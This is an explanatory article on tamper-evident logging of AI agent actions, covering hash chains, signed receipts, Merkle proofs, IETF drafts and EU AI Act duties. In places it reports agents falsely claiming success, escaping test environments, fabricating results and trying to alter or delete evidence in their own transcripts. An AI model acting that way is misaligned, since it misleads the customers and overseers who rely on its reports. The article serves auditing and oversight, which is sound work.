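# Tamper-evident logs of AI agent activity and what performance metrics drawn from them can show

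## What an agent's record is and what it would have to show

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as sending email, editing files or calling other software. Companies that run agents keep logs of what the agents did. People read these logs to find out what happened when something goes wrong, and programs use them to calculate performance figures, such as the share of tasks that the agent finished. A log is tamper-evident if a check can detect any later change to it. The basic techniques for this are decades old. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), the novelty is that the logs now cover agents, which take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that used to come only from human operators and cloud services.

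An airline's AI customer-service agent ends a conversation by telling the customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the card, but the airline's database contains no such refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses this example to introduce false success, a run in which the agent says the task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. Advani studied agents in test environments, where a researcher can check the database, but a real customer has no such access. If the money has not arrived after a week and the airline insists that its agent paid, the only account of the run may be the airline's own log.

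Several things could have happened. The agent may never have called the payment tool, or it may have called it and received an error. The refund may also have been started without the money having arrived yet. According to *Understanding refund statuses*, from the payment company Stripe, the status "Refunded" means only that Stripe has initiated the refund, and the customer should have the money after 5 to 10 business days. A refund can also stay pending because the merchant's balance is too low to cover it. Stripe's technical reference, *The Refund object*, lists five possible statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. If the log holds only the agent's closing sentence, a reader can't tell which of these cases occurred, even if the airline has kept the log honestly.

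### From the event to the judgement

The model first writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the payment tool, the amount and the payment to refund. Writing the call does not move any money. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools, sends the call to the payment tool. The tool makes the refund or fails to, and returns a result. The harness passes this result to the model, which then writes the sentence that the customer reads.

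A record is one logged entry about one event, and a log is an ordered set of records. A trajectory, which some engineers call a "transcript" or "trace", is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. The harness usually writes the records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the only writer in all of them, so an entry that looks like the payment tool's reply is the harness's copy of that reply. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and its harness, stores the logs and trajectories and can usually trim, export or delete them.

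A script, often the operator's own, then goes through the trajectories and marks each run as done or not done. A rule that checks for a confident closing message will count the $686 refund as a success, but a rule that checks the refund database will not. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Its sample test for a refund agent checks that the system holds a processed refund, separately from how the agent talked to the customer. The platform, which is the marketplace, vendor or service through which the agent works, may publish the percentage of runs marked as done, and a buyer or regulator who saw none of the runs judges the agent by it. That judgement is separated from the original payment by a record, a log and a metric, and somebody could drop or alter something at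 each stage.

Other parties may have their own records of the same event. The payment company, for example, keeps its own entry for a refund. Stripe's *How to trace a refund using reference numbers* explains that, for Visa and Mastercard charges, the customer's bank can use a reference number to trace the refund. In the airline dispute, that number would be better evidence than the airline's entire log.

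Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, presents a teaching case with such parallel accounts. A firm's agent emails documents, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment beforehand. For one email, three separate systems recorded the same recipient and attachment: the server that issues permissions logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log shows the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the permission server has no approval on file. That confirmation shows little more than that the interface logged a click under somebody's account. Zhao advises asking who wrote each record and who could change it. A configuration file cannot replace these records, because it shows what an agent could do without showing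 what it did.

### Six properties

A record would need six properties to settle the refund dispute, so asking only whether the log can be trusted is too coarse. The table gives one way each property could fail.

| Property | What it means | A failure in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The party named as the writer wrote the record | An entry carries the payment tool's name, but the harness made it up |
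| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since its writer wrote it | After the complaint, an employee changes "failed" to "succeeded" |
| Order | The records stand in the order in which the events happened | The log puts a supervisor's approval before the refund, and the supervisor approved it afterwards |
| Time | The event happened when the record places it | The airline pays on the day of the complaint and dates the entry a week earlier |
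| Completeness | Every event of the stated kind has a record | The agent issued the refund and then cancelled it, and the log has no entry for the cancellation |
| Truth of content | What the record describes happened as described | The entry shows $686 refunded, and no money moved |

Each can fail while the others hold. The backdated entry may come from the right writer, be in the right place in the sequence and have remained unaltered. The log that omits the cancellation may contain no false entries. Brömme (2026) makes a similar distinction in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. A cryptographic commitment can prove that a certain file existed in a certain form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it unnoticed, but it does not prove who wrote the file, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the content is true. Financial auditors have long made part of this distinction.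 ISA 315, the auditing standard that Zhao borrows from, treats occurrence (the events in the books happened) and completeness (the books contain every event) as separate things to test.

Completeness in this sense measures whether events are recorded, but a record of an event can still lack the detail needed to make it useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a call to a database but neither the query nor the data returned. The paper separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields retained in each entry.

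Whether a record is true depends on what the reader takes it to be about. "The agent told the customer that it had processed the refund" is a true record of a message, but it is a mistake to read it as a record of a payment. Using a count of closing messages to measure completed refunds repeats that mistake on every run.

### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which works as a fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. The same data always produce the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256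 hash.

Suppose the customer's lawyer received the hash of the refund record on the day of the conversation. When the airline later produces the record, the lawyer computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, the record is the same, byte for byte. The lawyer didn't need to see the record on the first day, and the hash doesn't reveal its readable content. But if the airline had kept the only copy of the hash next to the record, an employee who changed the record could have replaced the hash with a new one. The copy used for comparison therefore has to be stored where anyone who might change the record can't alter it.

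A digital signature ties the record to a key. The signer holds two matching keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Software combines the private key with the record to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether signature and record belong together:

signature = Sign(private key, record)

Verify(public key, record, signature) = yes or no

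If somebody changes even one character of a signed record, the signature check fails. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format for signed statements about single agent actions that relies on this check. A verifier needs only the records and the signer's public key, with no secret and no help from the signer.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, so its value as evidence depends on who holds that key. An airline that holds its own signing key can change "failed" to "succeeded" and sign the new version, and the signature will still be valid. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, gives the key to the platform that runs the log so that the agent cannot forge entries about itself.

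A message authentication code does a similar job with one shared secret. The writer computes a tag from the key and the record, and the other party, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation:

tag = MAC(shared key, record)

This is fast, and an intruder who lacks the key cannot forge a valid tag. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the airline and its payment company share a key, the payment company can tell from a valid tag that the airline wrote the record, because it knows that it did not write the record itself. A judge cannot tell which of the two made the tag, so a signature is better for a dispute in front of a third party.

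None of this shows that a record is complete or true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records about its own runs, the protection the harness computed over those records still passed verification.

Tamper evidence also does not prevent changes to a log, so a tamper-evident log is not tamper-proof. An employee with access to the server can still edit the refund entry or wipe the disk. Someone with the right comparison material can detect this by running a check, but the original entry may be unrecoverable. Zhao includes "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about agents. Signatures, together with a commitment to the log's state that another party holds, can support part of that claim, but Zhao lists "tamper-proof" itself as still out of reach.

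### Who might falsify a record

A technique protects a record against somebody in particular, so it helps to know the suspects.

The agent has the earliest opportunity to alter the record. It writes its own closing message, and if its tools can edit files on the machine that holds the log, it can edit the log. It also has a motive, because a run that looks finished will usually count as finished. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from large developers went against what users wanted, escaped a test environment or made up results. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 incident, in which investigators found agents trying to alter or delete evidence in their transcripts.

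The operator has the most access to the log and often the most to lose, such as the refund, damages, a contract, or a success rate that its sales staff quote to customers. It also has a reason to want a log that it cannot secretly change. If an airline's agent did pay a refund and the customer denies it, a log that the airline's own staff could have edited is weak evidence.

An intruder wants to hide a break-in or shift the blame for it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do) can overwrite. Operating systems have long had better protections, such as a setting that lets programs add lines to a log but not change old ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders entries,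 or shows different versions of the log to different people. Their design protects entries recorded before the takeover. After that, the attacker controls the recorder, so no seal can guarantee that new entries are true.

The platform can tamper with a log it controls in any way an operator could, though this is easy to overlook because the platform often appears neutral. Moving the signing key from the agent to the platform rules out tampering by the agent but not by the platform. A marketplace that takes a share of each sale benefits when the agents it lists look reliable, and a service whose outage caused the failed refund may prefer a log in which the agent made the error.

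### Logs for debugging and logs for evidence

Most developers of agent logs designed them to help engineers find bugs, not to guard against tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that the usual monitoring tools assume a cooperative operator, who produces the log, reads it and remains free to change it. This assumption is sensible for debugging, since an engineer who falsified her own error log would mislead only herself. She can delete noisy entries, keep one run in ten to save space, and overwrite last month's files. In a dispute, these habits undermine the log as evidence, because nobody outside the company can tell routine tidying from concealment.

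Evidence has to hold up even when it goes against the operator's interests. An IETF draft of April 2026 describes the record that courts, regulators and insurers would need. It must be captured at the time of the action, show any omissions or later changes, and allow an outsider to check it without the operator's cooperation. Logs under the operator's control do not meet this standard, according to the draft.

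Few agent systems keep tamper-evident logs. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where each entry contains the hash of the one before; and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Dai and colleagues ask for more than tamper protection. They call a record "hearsay" if it rests only on its writer's account, and "evidentiary" if someone who was not there can check it without trusting that writer. Of the sixteen frameworks they examined, thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the agent's own software writes.

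## What a record contains and how an agent submits it

Engineers proposed several formats in 2026 for agent records that an outsider could check. The first email in Zhao's teaching case, the one with a user's approval on file, can serve as an example. The agent sends it at 10:02:14 on 4 March 2026. As one of Sahu's action receipts, the record could look like this, with an invented recipient and shortened hashes:

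```
{"step_id":"tx-19",
 "action_id":"send_email",
 "params":{"attachment_sha256":"9f2c...e1",
           "grant":"g-5531",
           "to":"counsel@example.org"},
 "success":true,
 "ts_ms":1772618534000,
 "actor":{"agent":"doc-agent/2.4.1","user":"user:alvarez"},
 "prev_hash":"5d07...b3",
 "public_key":"c41e...08",
 "signature":"77fa...2d"}
```

A real receipt is a single line with no spaces between the fields. The "params" field holds the details of the action, "ts_ms" is the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, and "prev_hash" is the hash of the previous receipt, which links the receipts into a chain.

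### From the tool call to the acknowledgement

Software can record a tool call from inside the agent or from a gateway, a separate server that tool calls pass through. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder of the same name that an engineer can add to an agent with one line of Python. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that checks who is making the call, allows or refuses it, and logs the decision. A gateway records only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in file, shell and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway.

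The recorder copies the tool's name and arguments from the call, then adds an identifier for the record, the agent's name, the user the agent acts for, and the time on the recorder's clock. The recorder can't include the result if it writes the record before the action, but if it waits until afterwards, the record can't show that anyone checked the permission first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) addresses this by requiring a field that marks each record as written before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it calls for two records of any action that changes something outside the agent, one for the permission and one for the result.

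The recorder fills in that field itself, so the field is only as reliable as the recorder. In Sharif's worked example, the record of a sanctions check is marked "pre_execution", but it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check had run.

Next, the recorder turns the fields into bytes in a fixed order, hashes them and signs the result. Sharif's procedure leaves out the signature field, puts the other fields in the standard order, hashes them with SHA-256, signs the hash with the private key and adds the signature to the record. Sahu's receipts use a different signature scheme, Ed25519, and include the signer's public key. A forger could sign a false receipt with their own key and include the matching public key, and the signature would still be valid. Sahu therefore requires the verifier to compare the public key with a copy from a source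 other than the receipt.

A signed record takes little time compared with a model call. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds per signed record, and the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

The last step is to send the record to the log. In Sahu's format this can mean adding a line to a file on the same machine, with no acknowledgement. If another party runs the log, its server checks the fields and the signature, stores the record and sends back an acknowledgement. A signed acknowledgement that contains the record's hash gives the operator proof that the log's owner received the record.

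The word "receipt" is confusing here because it refers to two things, neither of which proves that the email arrived. Sahu's action receipt is a statement from the agent's side about what the agent did. Sahu also discusses RFC 9943, an IETF document on supply-chain records, in which a receipt comes from the log and proves that the log registered a statement.

Kodathala uses the word for a QR code showing that a particular user authorised a particular message. The code is meant to survive being forwarded as a picture. On average, 94% of the codes still verified across eight kinds of handling, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, while an Ed25519 signature over the image file verified only on the untouched original. But the QR code relies on a shared key, so it is weaker evidence than a signature.

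If no acknowledgement comes back, the recorder can't tell whether the network lost the record or only the reply. It can safely send the record again if each record has a unique identifier, because the server can then discard any duplicate. The system's designer decides whether the agent may continue in the meantime. Kodathala's gateway logs its decision before it returns permission, so a call that goes through the gateway can't run before its log entry exists. Sahu designed the receipts for machines that may have no network connection, where waiting for a remote log would stop the agent.

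### Why the order of the bytes matters

The example record is written in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The order of the pairs has no meaning in JSON, so these two lines describe the same email:

```
{"to":"counsel@example.org","attachment":"brief.pdf"}
{"attachment":"brief.pdf","to":"counsel@example.org"}
```

A hash function works on the bytes, however, so it produces unrelated hashes for these two lines. Adding a space or writing 5.0 instead of 5 also changes the hash. Databases and software libraries often rearrange JSON, so without some precaution, a record nobody had tampered with could fail its check just because someone exported it from one system to another.

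The precaution is a canonical encoding, a rule that allows only one sequence of bytes for any given content. Sharif uses a published rule, RFC 8785, which sorts the field names and fixes the spacing and the form of numbers. Sahu defines a separate rule, which puts the outer fields in a set order starting with "step_id" and the names inside "params" in alphabetical order. In one receipt from Sahu's test data, the names inside "params" are in the order rule_id, tier, class in the stored line, but class, rule_id, tier in the signed bytes. A verifier that checked the signature against the stored order would reject this receipt even though it is genuine.

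Even with such a rule, some cases can go wrong because programming languages differ in how they print fractions and sort certain rare characters. Sahu advises operators to write quantities as whole numbers of a small unit, so a refund of $686 would be 68600 cents.

Sahu links each record to the previous one by hashing the previous line exactly as it stands in the file, rather than its canonical encoding. Verifiers then don't need to agree on any ordering, and the link also covers extra fields that they don't recognise. However, any program that reformats the file breaks the links. Sharif's links survive reformatting if both sides implement RFC 8785 in the same way, so they are safer for logs that pass through several databases. Sahu's method suits a file that goes straight from the recorder to the auditor. It has a small gap, though, because the signature doesn't cover extra fields, so those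 on the newest receipt are unprotected until the next receipt arrives.

### The formats proposed in 2026

Sharif's and Sahu's formats are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. Both are individual drafts, meaning that no IETF working group has adopted them, and neither is a standard. Sahu lists seven other proposals for similar records, including Sharif's, and takes the overlap as evidence that the need is real. With so many formats, a company that picks one now may find that its auditor's software reads a different one.

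A third document, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has more institutional weight. It explains how to use existing internet standards to identify agents and give them permissions. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads adopted the draft and has since replaced it with its own version, *AI Identity Management System*. This version is also still a work in progress and, as Zhao points out, creates no legal duty.

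Kasselman and colleagues don't define a record format. They require tamper-evident audit records and list seven things that the records must cover at a minimum:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision whether to allow it
- the time and an identifier that connects related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
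- any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause

The working group's version keeps a list of seven minimum fields. The table compares the list with the two individual drafts.

| | Sharif | Sahu | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Individual draft | Individual draft | Working-group draft |
| Required content | Twelve fields | Seven fields | Seven items, no set format |
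| Agent's identity | Required | Optional | Required |
| Recipient of an email | Only inside a hash | Up to the operator | Not required |
| Result of the action | One of five outcomes | Success or no success | Not required |
| Signature | Optional | Required | No method given |

Zhao notes that the working group's minimum fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. An operator could meet the minimum with a log that shows only that the agent had permission to send an email, without naming the recipient. Such a log would not show whether the firm in Zhao's case had followed its approval policy. OWASP, which publishes software-security guidance, does ask operators to log these arguments.

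Sharif's records store the arguments only as a hash. An auditor who has the original arguments from another source can hash them and compare, but needs every argument, including the text of the email. The auditor also has to know how the recorder arranged the arguments, which Sharif does not specify for this hash. In Sahu's format, the operator decides what goes into "params", so a record need not name the recipient as the example above does.

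For the $686 refund, the result matters more than the recipient. A log with only the working group's minimum would show that the airline's agent had permission to make the refund, but not whether the refund went through. Sharif allows five outcomes (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated), and Sahu's "success" field is either true or false. A refund that Stripe lists as pending fits neither scheme well. Sharif's event types also don't include a message to the customer, so the agent's promise of the money might appear only as a hash, if at all.

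Another draft submitted to the IETF addresses part of the problem with the arguments. One record contains a hash of the exact bytes of the request that somebody authorised, and a paired record contains a hash of the request the agent then sent. If the recipient changed in between, the hashes differ.

### Keeping private content out of the log

Operators have good reason to leave content out of these records, which they keep for a long time and share with outsiders. An email copied into a log reaches more people than it would in a mailbox. Sahu recommends recording identifiers, counts and hashes instead of message texts and files, and Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs. Halo-record stores a hash of each argument and a redacted summary. It finds passwords and personal data to redact by searching for common patterns, so it misses anything that doesn't match one.

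A hash hides its content only if nobody can guess the content. An attacker can hash likely contents one after another until one matches. Sharif writes that a content hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is mathematically true but doesn't prevent this attack. The input hash in Sharif's worked example begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". That value is evidently a placeholder, but the method works just as well on real data. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts up to $1,000, counted in cents, and a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within seconds.

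The usual defence against guessing is a salt, a long random value that the recorder adds to the content before hashing. The operator keeps the salt outside the log and gives it to the auditor along with the content. An attacker without the salt would have to guess both it and the content. Sharif's format has an optional random value in each record, but it is meant to catch replayed records. It does not help against guessing, because it is visible in the record and is not part of the hash of the arguments.

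The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in many cases lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. But deleting a record from a chained log looks like tampering, because the next record contains the deleted record's hash.

An operator can make payloads, such as the text of an email, erasable by encrypting each one under its own key and keeping the keys outside the log. The log's hashes cover the encrypted bytes. To erase the email, the operator destroys its key. The bytes in the log stay the same, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the email any more, even in old backups of the log. However, an outsider can't confirm that the operator destroyed every copy of the key.

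The aiAuthZ gateway encrypts all payloads under one master key. To erase a payload, it clears the encrypted data from the row, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction as a new event. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", although no key is deleted. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover a hash of the content and the gateway's decision, not the encrypted data. This method is simpler to run than thousands of separate keys, but it erases less, because a backup from before the redaction still contains the payload and the master key can still decrypt it. The hash of the content also stays in the row, so someone could still recover a redacted phone number by guessing.

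Sharif replaces the whole record with a tombstone, a stub that keeps the record's identifier, its time and the hash of the deleted original, so that a verifier can accept the gap in the chain. Sharif also recommends keeping the hash of the content, which carries the same risk that someone could guess the content. A dishonest operator could also remove an embarrassing record and enter a privacy request as the reason, and validators would still accept the chain. The stub at least shows that a record existed, and an auditor can ask to see the request.

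### What EU law requires

Much of the marketing for agent logs refers to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires less than many summaries suggest. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The second paragraph gives the purposes of these logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Only the third paragraph lists minimum contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification. The list, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, covers the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the results.

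Article 12 does not specify which events and fields to record for any other high-risk system, and it does not mention hashes or signatures. Zhao concludes that the article requires recording but does not say which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who must write them. An operator could comply with the article and still be unable to show whether a person had approved an email.

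The duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the start date for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that refunds airline tickets probably belongs to neither group.

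Many vendors' pages still give August 2026 as the date, as does Sharif's draft, which appeared more than three weeks after the amendment took effect. The draft's compliance checklist also presents the list for biometric systems as if it applied to high-risk systems in general, so operators should check it against the Act before relying on it.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that refers to it. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what to log for monitoring after a system goes on sale. The plan is to make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so that companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding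 legal requirements.

Neither standard was final as of the latest status Zhao reports. ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, part of the final approval phase, since 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1 was still "Under Approval" on 29 September. Sharif claims that the draft supports both but gives the wrong title for each, describing ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency.

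## How later changes are detected with hash chains, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

The "prev_hash" field in the receipt for the email of 4 March makes the log a hash chain, because each record holds the hash of the one before. A hash chain for the refund dispute might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters each:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
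| 1 | Customer asks for a refund of $686 | 0000 | a31c |
| 2 | Payment tool returns "failed" | a31c | 7e90 |
| 3 | Agent tells the customer that it has refunded $686 | 7e90 | c4d2 |
| 4 | Customer ends the conversation | c4d2 | 18fb |

A verifier computes the last column from the records and checks that each value appears as the previous hash in the next record.

Suppose an employee changes "failed" to "succeeded" in record 2. The hash of record 2 is now e655, but record 3 still contains the old hash, 7e90, so the verifier finds a break between them. If the employee deletes record 2 instead, record 3 follows record 1, whose hash, a31c, doesn't match 7e90 either. Moving record 2 after record 3 breaks all three links, because each of the last three records now follows the wrong one. A break shows roughly where the damage is, but not what the log contained before or whether an employee or a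 faulty disk changed it.

### What a chain on its own misses

The employee could hide the change by also updating the hashes that follow it. After changing record 2, she writes its new hash, e655, into record 3. This changes the hash of record 3, so she writes the new hash into record 4. Now every link fits and the verifier finds nothing. She needs only access to the file, and a computer can rehash a million short records in seconds. Signatures on the records would stop an intruder who lacks the private key, but they would not stop an airline that signs the records with its own key.

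She could also delete records 3 and 4. Records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, because no record refers to the ones after it. Cutting off the end of a log like this is called truncation. Attackers often want to hide the newest entries. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) points out that an intruder will naturally want to delete the entries from just before the break-in.

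Both tricks fail if someone outside the airline noted on the first day that the log had four records and ended in 18fb. The rewritten chain ends in a different hash, and the shortened one has no fourth record. A short commitment to a log's state, like this one, is called a checkpoint. The protection depends on how often checkpoints are sent outside the operator's control and on who keeps them.

### Keys that the machine erases

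Some machines can't send out checkpoints all the time. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for devices that only occasionally contact a trusted server, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer now and then. The device and the server share a secret key, A₀, at the start. For each entry *j*, the device encrypts the data, extends a hash chain, computes an authentication tag over the new end of the chain, and then changes the key:

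```
Y_j     = H(Y_(j-1), encrypted entry j, type of entry j)
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j)
```

The device then erases the key A_j. An intruder who takes over the device after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ and can compute every later key, but can't recover A₅₀₀ or any earlier key, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The encryption keys for the old entries also come from the erased keys, so the intruder can't read those entries or replace them with forgeries that carry valid tags. The server still has A₀, so it can compute all the keys and check every tag.

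The intruder can still delete entries. If entries 480 to 500 are deleted and the log continues, the next entry needs A₄₈₀, which no longer exists on the device, so the server will detect the gap. According to Schneier and Kelsey, preventing deletion would require a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

No arrangement of keys protects the entries written after the break-in, because the intruder has the current key and can give a false entry a valid tag. Contacting the server more often shortens the time that false entries go unnoticed. Schneier and Kelsey describe the frequency as a setting that the designer adjusts according to how often break-ins seem likely.

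Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in the design. First, an intruder can cut the log off at entry 479 and write nothing more. The server has no record of how many entries there should be, so it can't distinguish the cut log from an idle one. Closing the log properly prevents this, because the device adds a final entry and erases the last key, but a log still in use has no final entry. Second, an auditor who has a copy of the log but not the keys recomputes the hash chain and asks the server to confirm only the newest tag. An intruder can rewrite entries from before the break-in, recompute the chain, and tag its new end with the stolen key. The server will confirm that tag, and the forgery is detected only when the server receives the full log and checks every tag.

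Ma and Tsudik's remedy combines all the signatures in a log into one running signature and erases the individual ones. Nobody can extract a signature from the combination, so an intruder can't make a combined signature that fits a shortened log. But a failed check shows only that something in the log is wrong, and checking one entry means checking them all.

Evolving keys suit an honest operator whose agent might misbehave or whose machine might be compromised. An agent that gains control of its host halfway through a run can't rewrite the first half of the log. Evolving keys offer little protection against the operator itself, because an airline that wanted to falsify its log later could keep a copy of the initial key, A₀.

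### Proving one record among a million

A hash chain is also slow to check. To prove that one refund is in a log of a million records, the airline would have to send the hashes of all the records after it, which could be most of the log. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. With eight records the tree looks like this, where h(1–4) is the hash that covers records 1 to 4:

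```
                     root = h(1–8)
                /                    \
           h(1–4)                    h(5–8)
          /      \                  /      \
      h(1–2)    h(3–4)          h(5–6)    h(7–8)
      /   \      /   \          /   \      /   \
     h1   h2    h3   h4        h5   h6    h7   h8
```

Suppose the customer's lawyer holds the root and the airline presents record 3. The airline adds three hashes, h4, h(1–2) and h(5–8), and the lawyer computes:

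```
h3           = H(record 3)
h(3–4)       = H(h3, h4)
h(1–4)       = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))
root         = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))
```

If the result equals the stored root, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form and at this position. This is an inclusion proof, and it shows the lawyer nothing of the other seven records except hashes.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a Merkle log for agents that run on a person's own computer and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

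As with a hash chain, someone with full control of the computer can change a record, rebuild the Merkle tree and present the new root. Zhang's log guards against the agent but not against an administrator, who could stop the program and edit its storage directly. Only comparing the new root with an earlier one held by someone else would reveal the change.

The holder of an old root also needs to know that the log has only grown since. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, explains the proof with a log that had 7 records and now has 13. The server sends six hashes: h(1–4), h(5–6), h7, h8, h(9–12) and h13. From the first three, the reader recomputes the old root, and from all six the new one:

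```
old root (7)  = H(h(1–4), H(h(5–6), h7))

new root (13) = H( H(h(1–4), H(h(5–6), H(h7, h8))),
                   H(h(9–12), h13) )
```

If both results match the roots that the reader holds, the first seven records are the same in both versions, and the reader has confirmed this without looking at any of them. This is a consistency proof. It exposes truncation as well as editing, because there is no valid proof from a log of 13 records to a shorter one. The proof stays small for large logs because its length also grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

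### A log run by someone nobody trusts

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that a machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever runs the log might be dishonest from the first entry, as a customer who suspects the airline would.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients submit events, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. After each event, the logger signs a commitment to the whole log so far, and the client immediately passes it to the auditors. From then on, the client can no longer conspire with the logger to remove the event. The design trusts clients only while they submit an event, and it needs at least one incorruptible auditor. Auditors demand inclusion proofs for single events and consistency proofs between commitments. To provide these proofs, Crosby and Wallach developed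 the history tree, a Merkle tree from which the logger can reconstruct the root as it stood after any earlier event.

Crosby and Wallach tested their Merkle tree log on 4 million entries that 13 servers in their department had produced in 106 hours, repeated 20 times to make a log of 80 million. One processor core could add 1,750 events per second. Signing used 83% of the processor's time, and they estimated that the core could add 10,500 events per second if other machines did the signing. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log averaged about 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the same proof would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

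In Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype, the Merkle tree almost doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14.0-gigabyte log. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 per second for older events scattered across the disk. It used SHA-1, a hash function that researchers broke in 2017, so a log built today would need longer hashes. Even so, the prototype could have logged more than a thousand agents on one core if each agent produced one event per second, the rate that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

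Crosby and Wallach stress that a tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. If the logger knows that nobody will ever check a certain commitment, it can falsify the events behind that commitment without risk. Auditors can check a random sample, as long as every commitment has some chance of being included. An advertised "Merkle-tree audit log" is tamper-evident only in theory if its operator can't name anyone who requests proofs from it.

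Each record in a history tree can also carry a label, such as a refund amount, and each branch then stores the largest amount beneath it. When an auditor asks for all refunds above $500, the logger may leave out a branch only if its largest amount is $500 or less. The auditor can check this because the hashes cover the labels. If the label were the result of a run, an operator that publishes a success rate could prove that its list of failed runs includes every run logged as a failure. The proof would not reveal failures logged as successes or not logged at all.

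### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest airline could keep two versions of its log, showing the customer's lawyer one that contains a supervisor's approval of the refund and the regulator one that omits it. Each version is append-only, so both readers receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Standards documents call this equivocation, and engineers also call it a fork or a split view.

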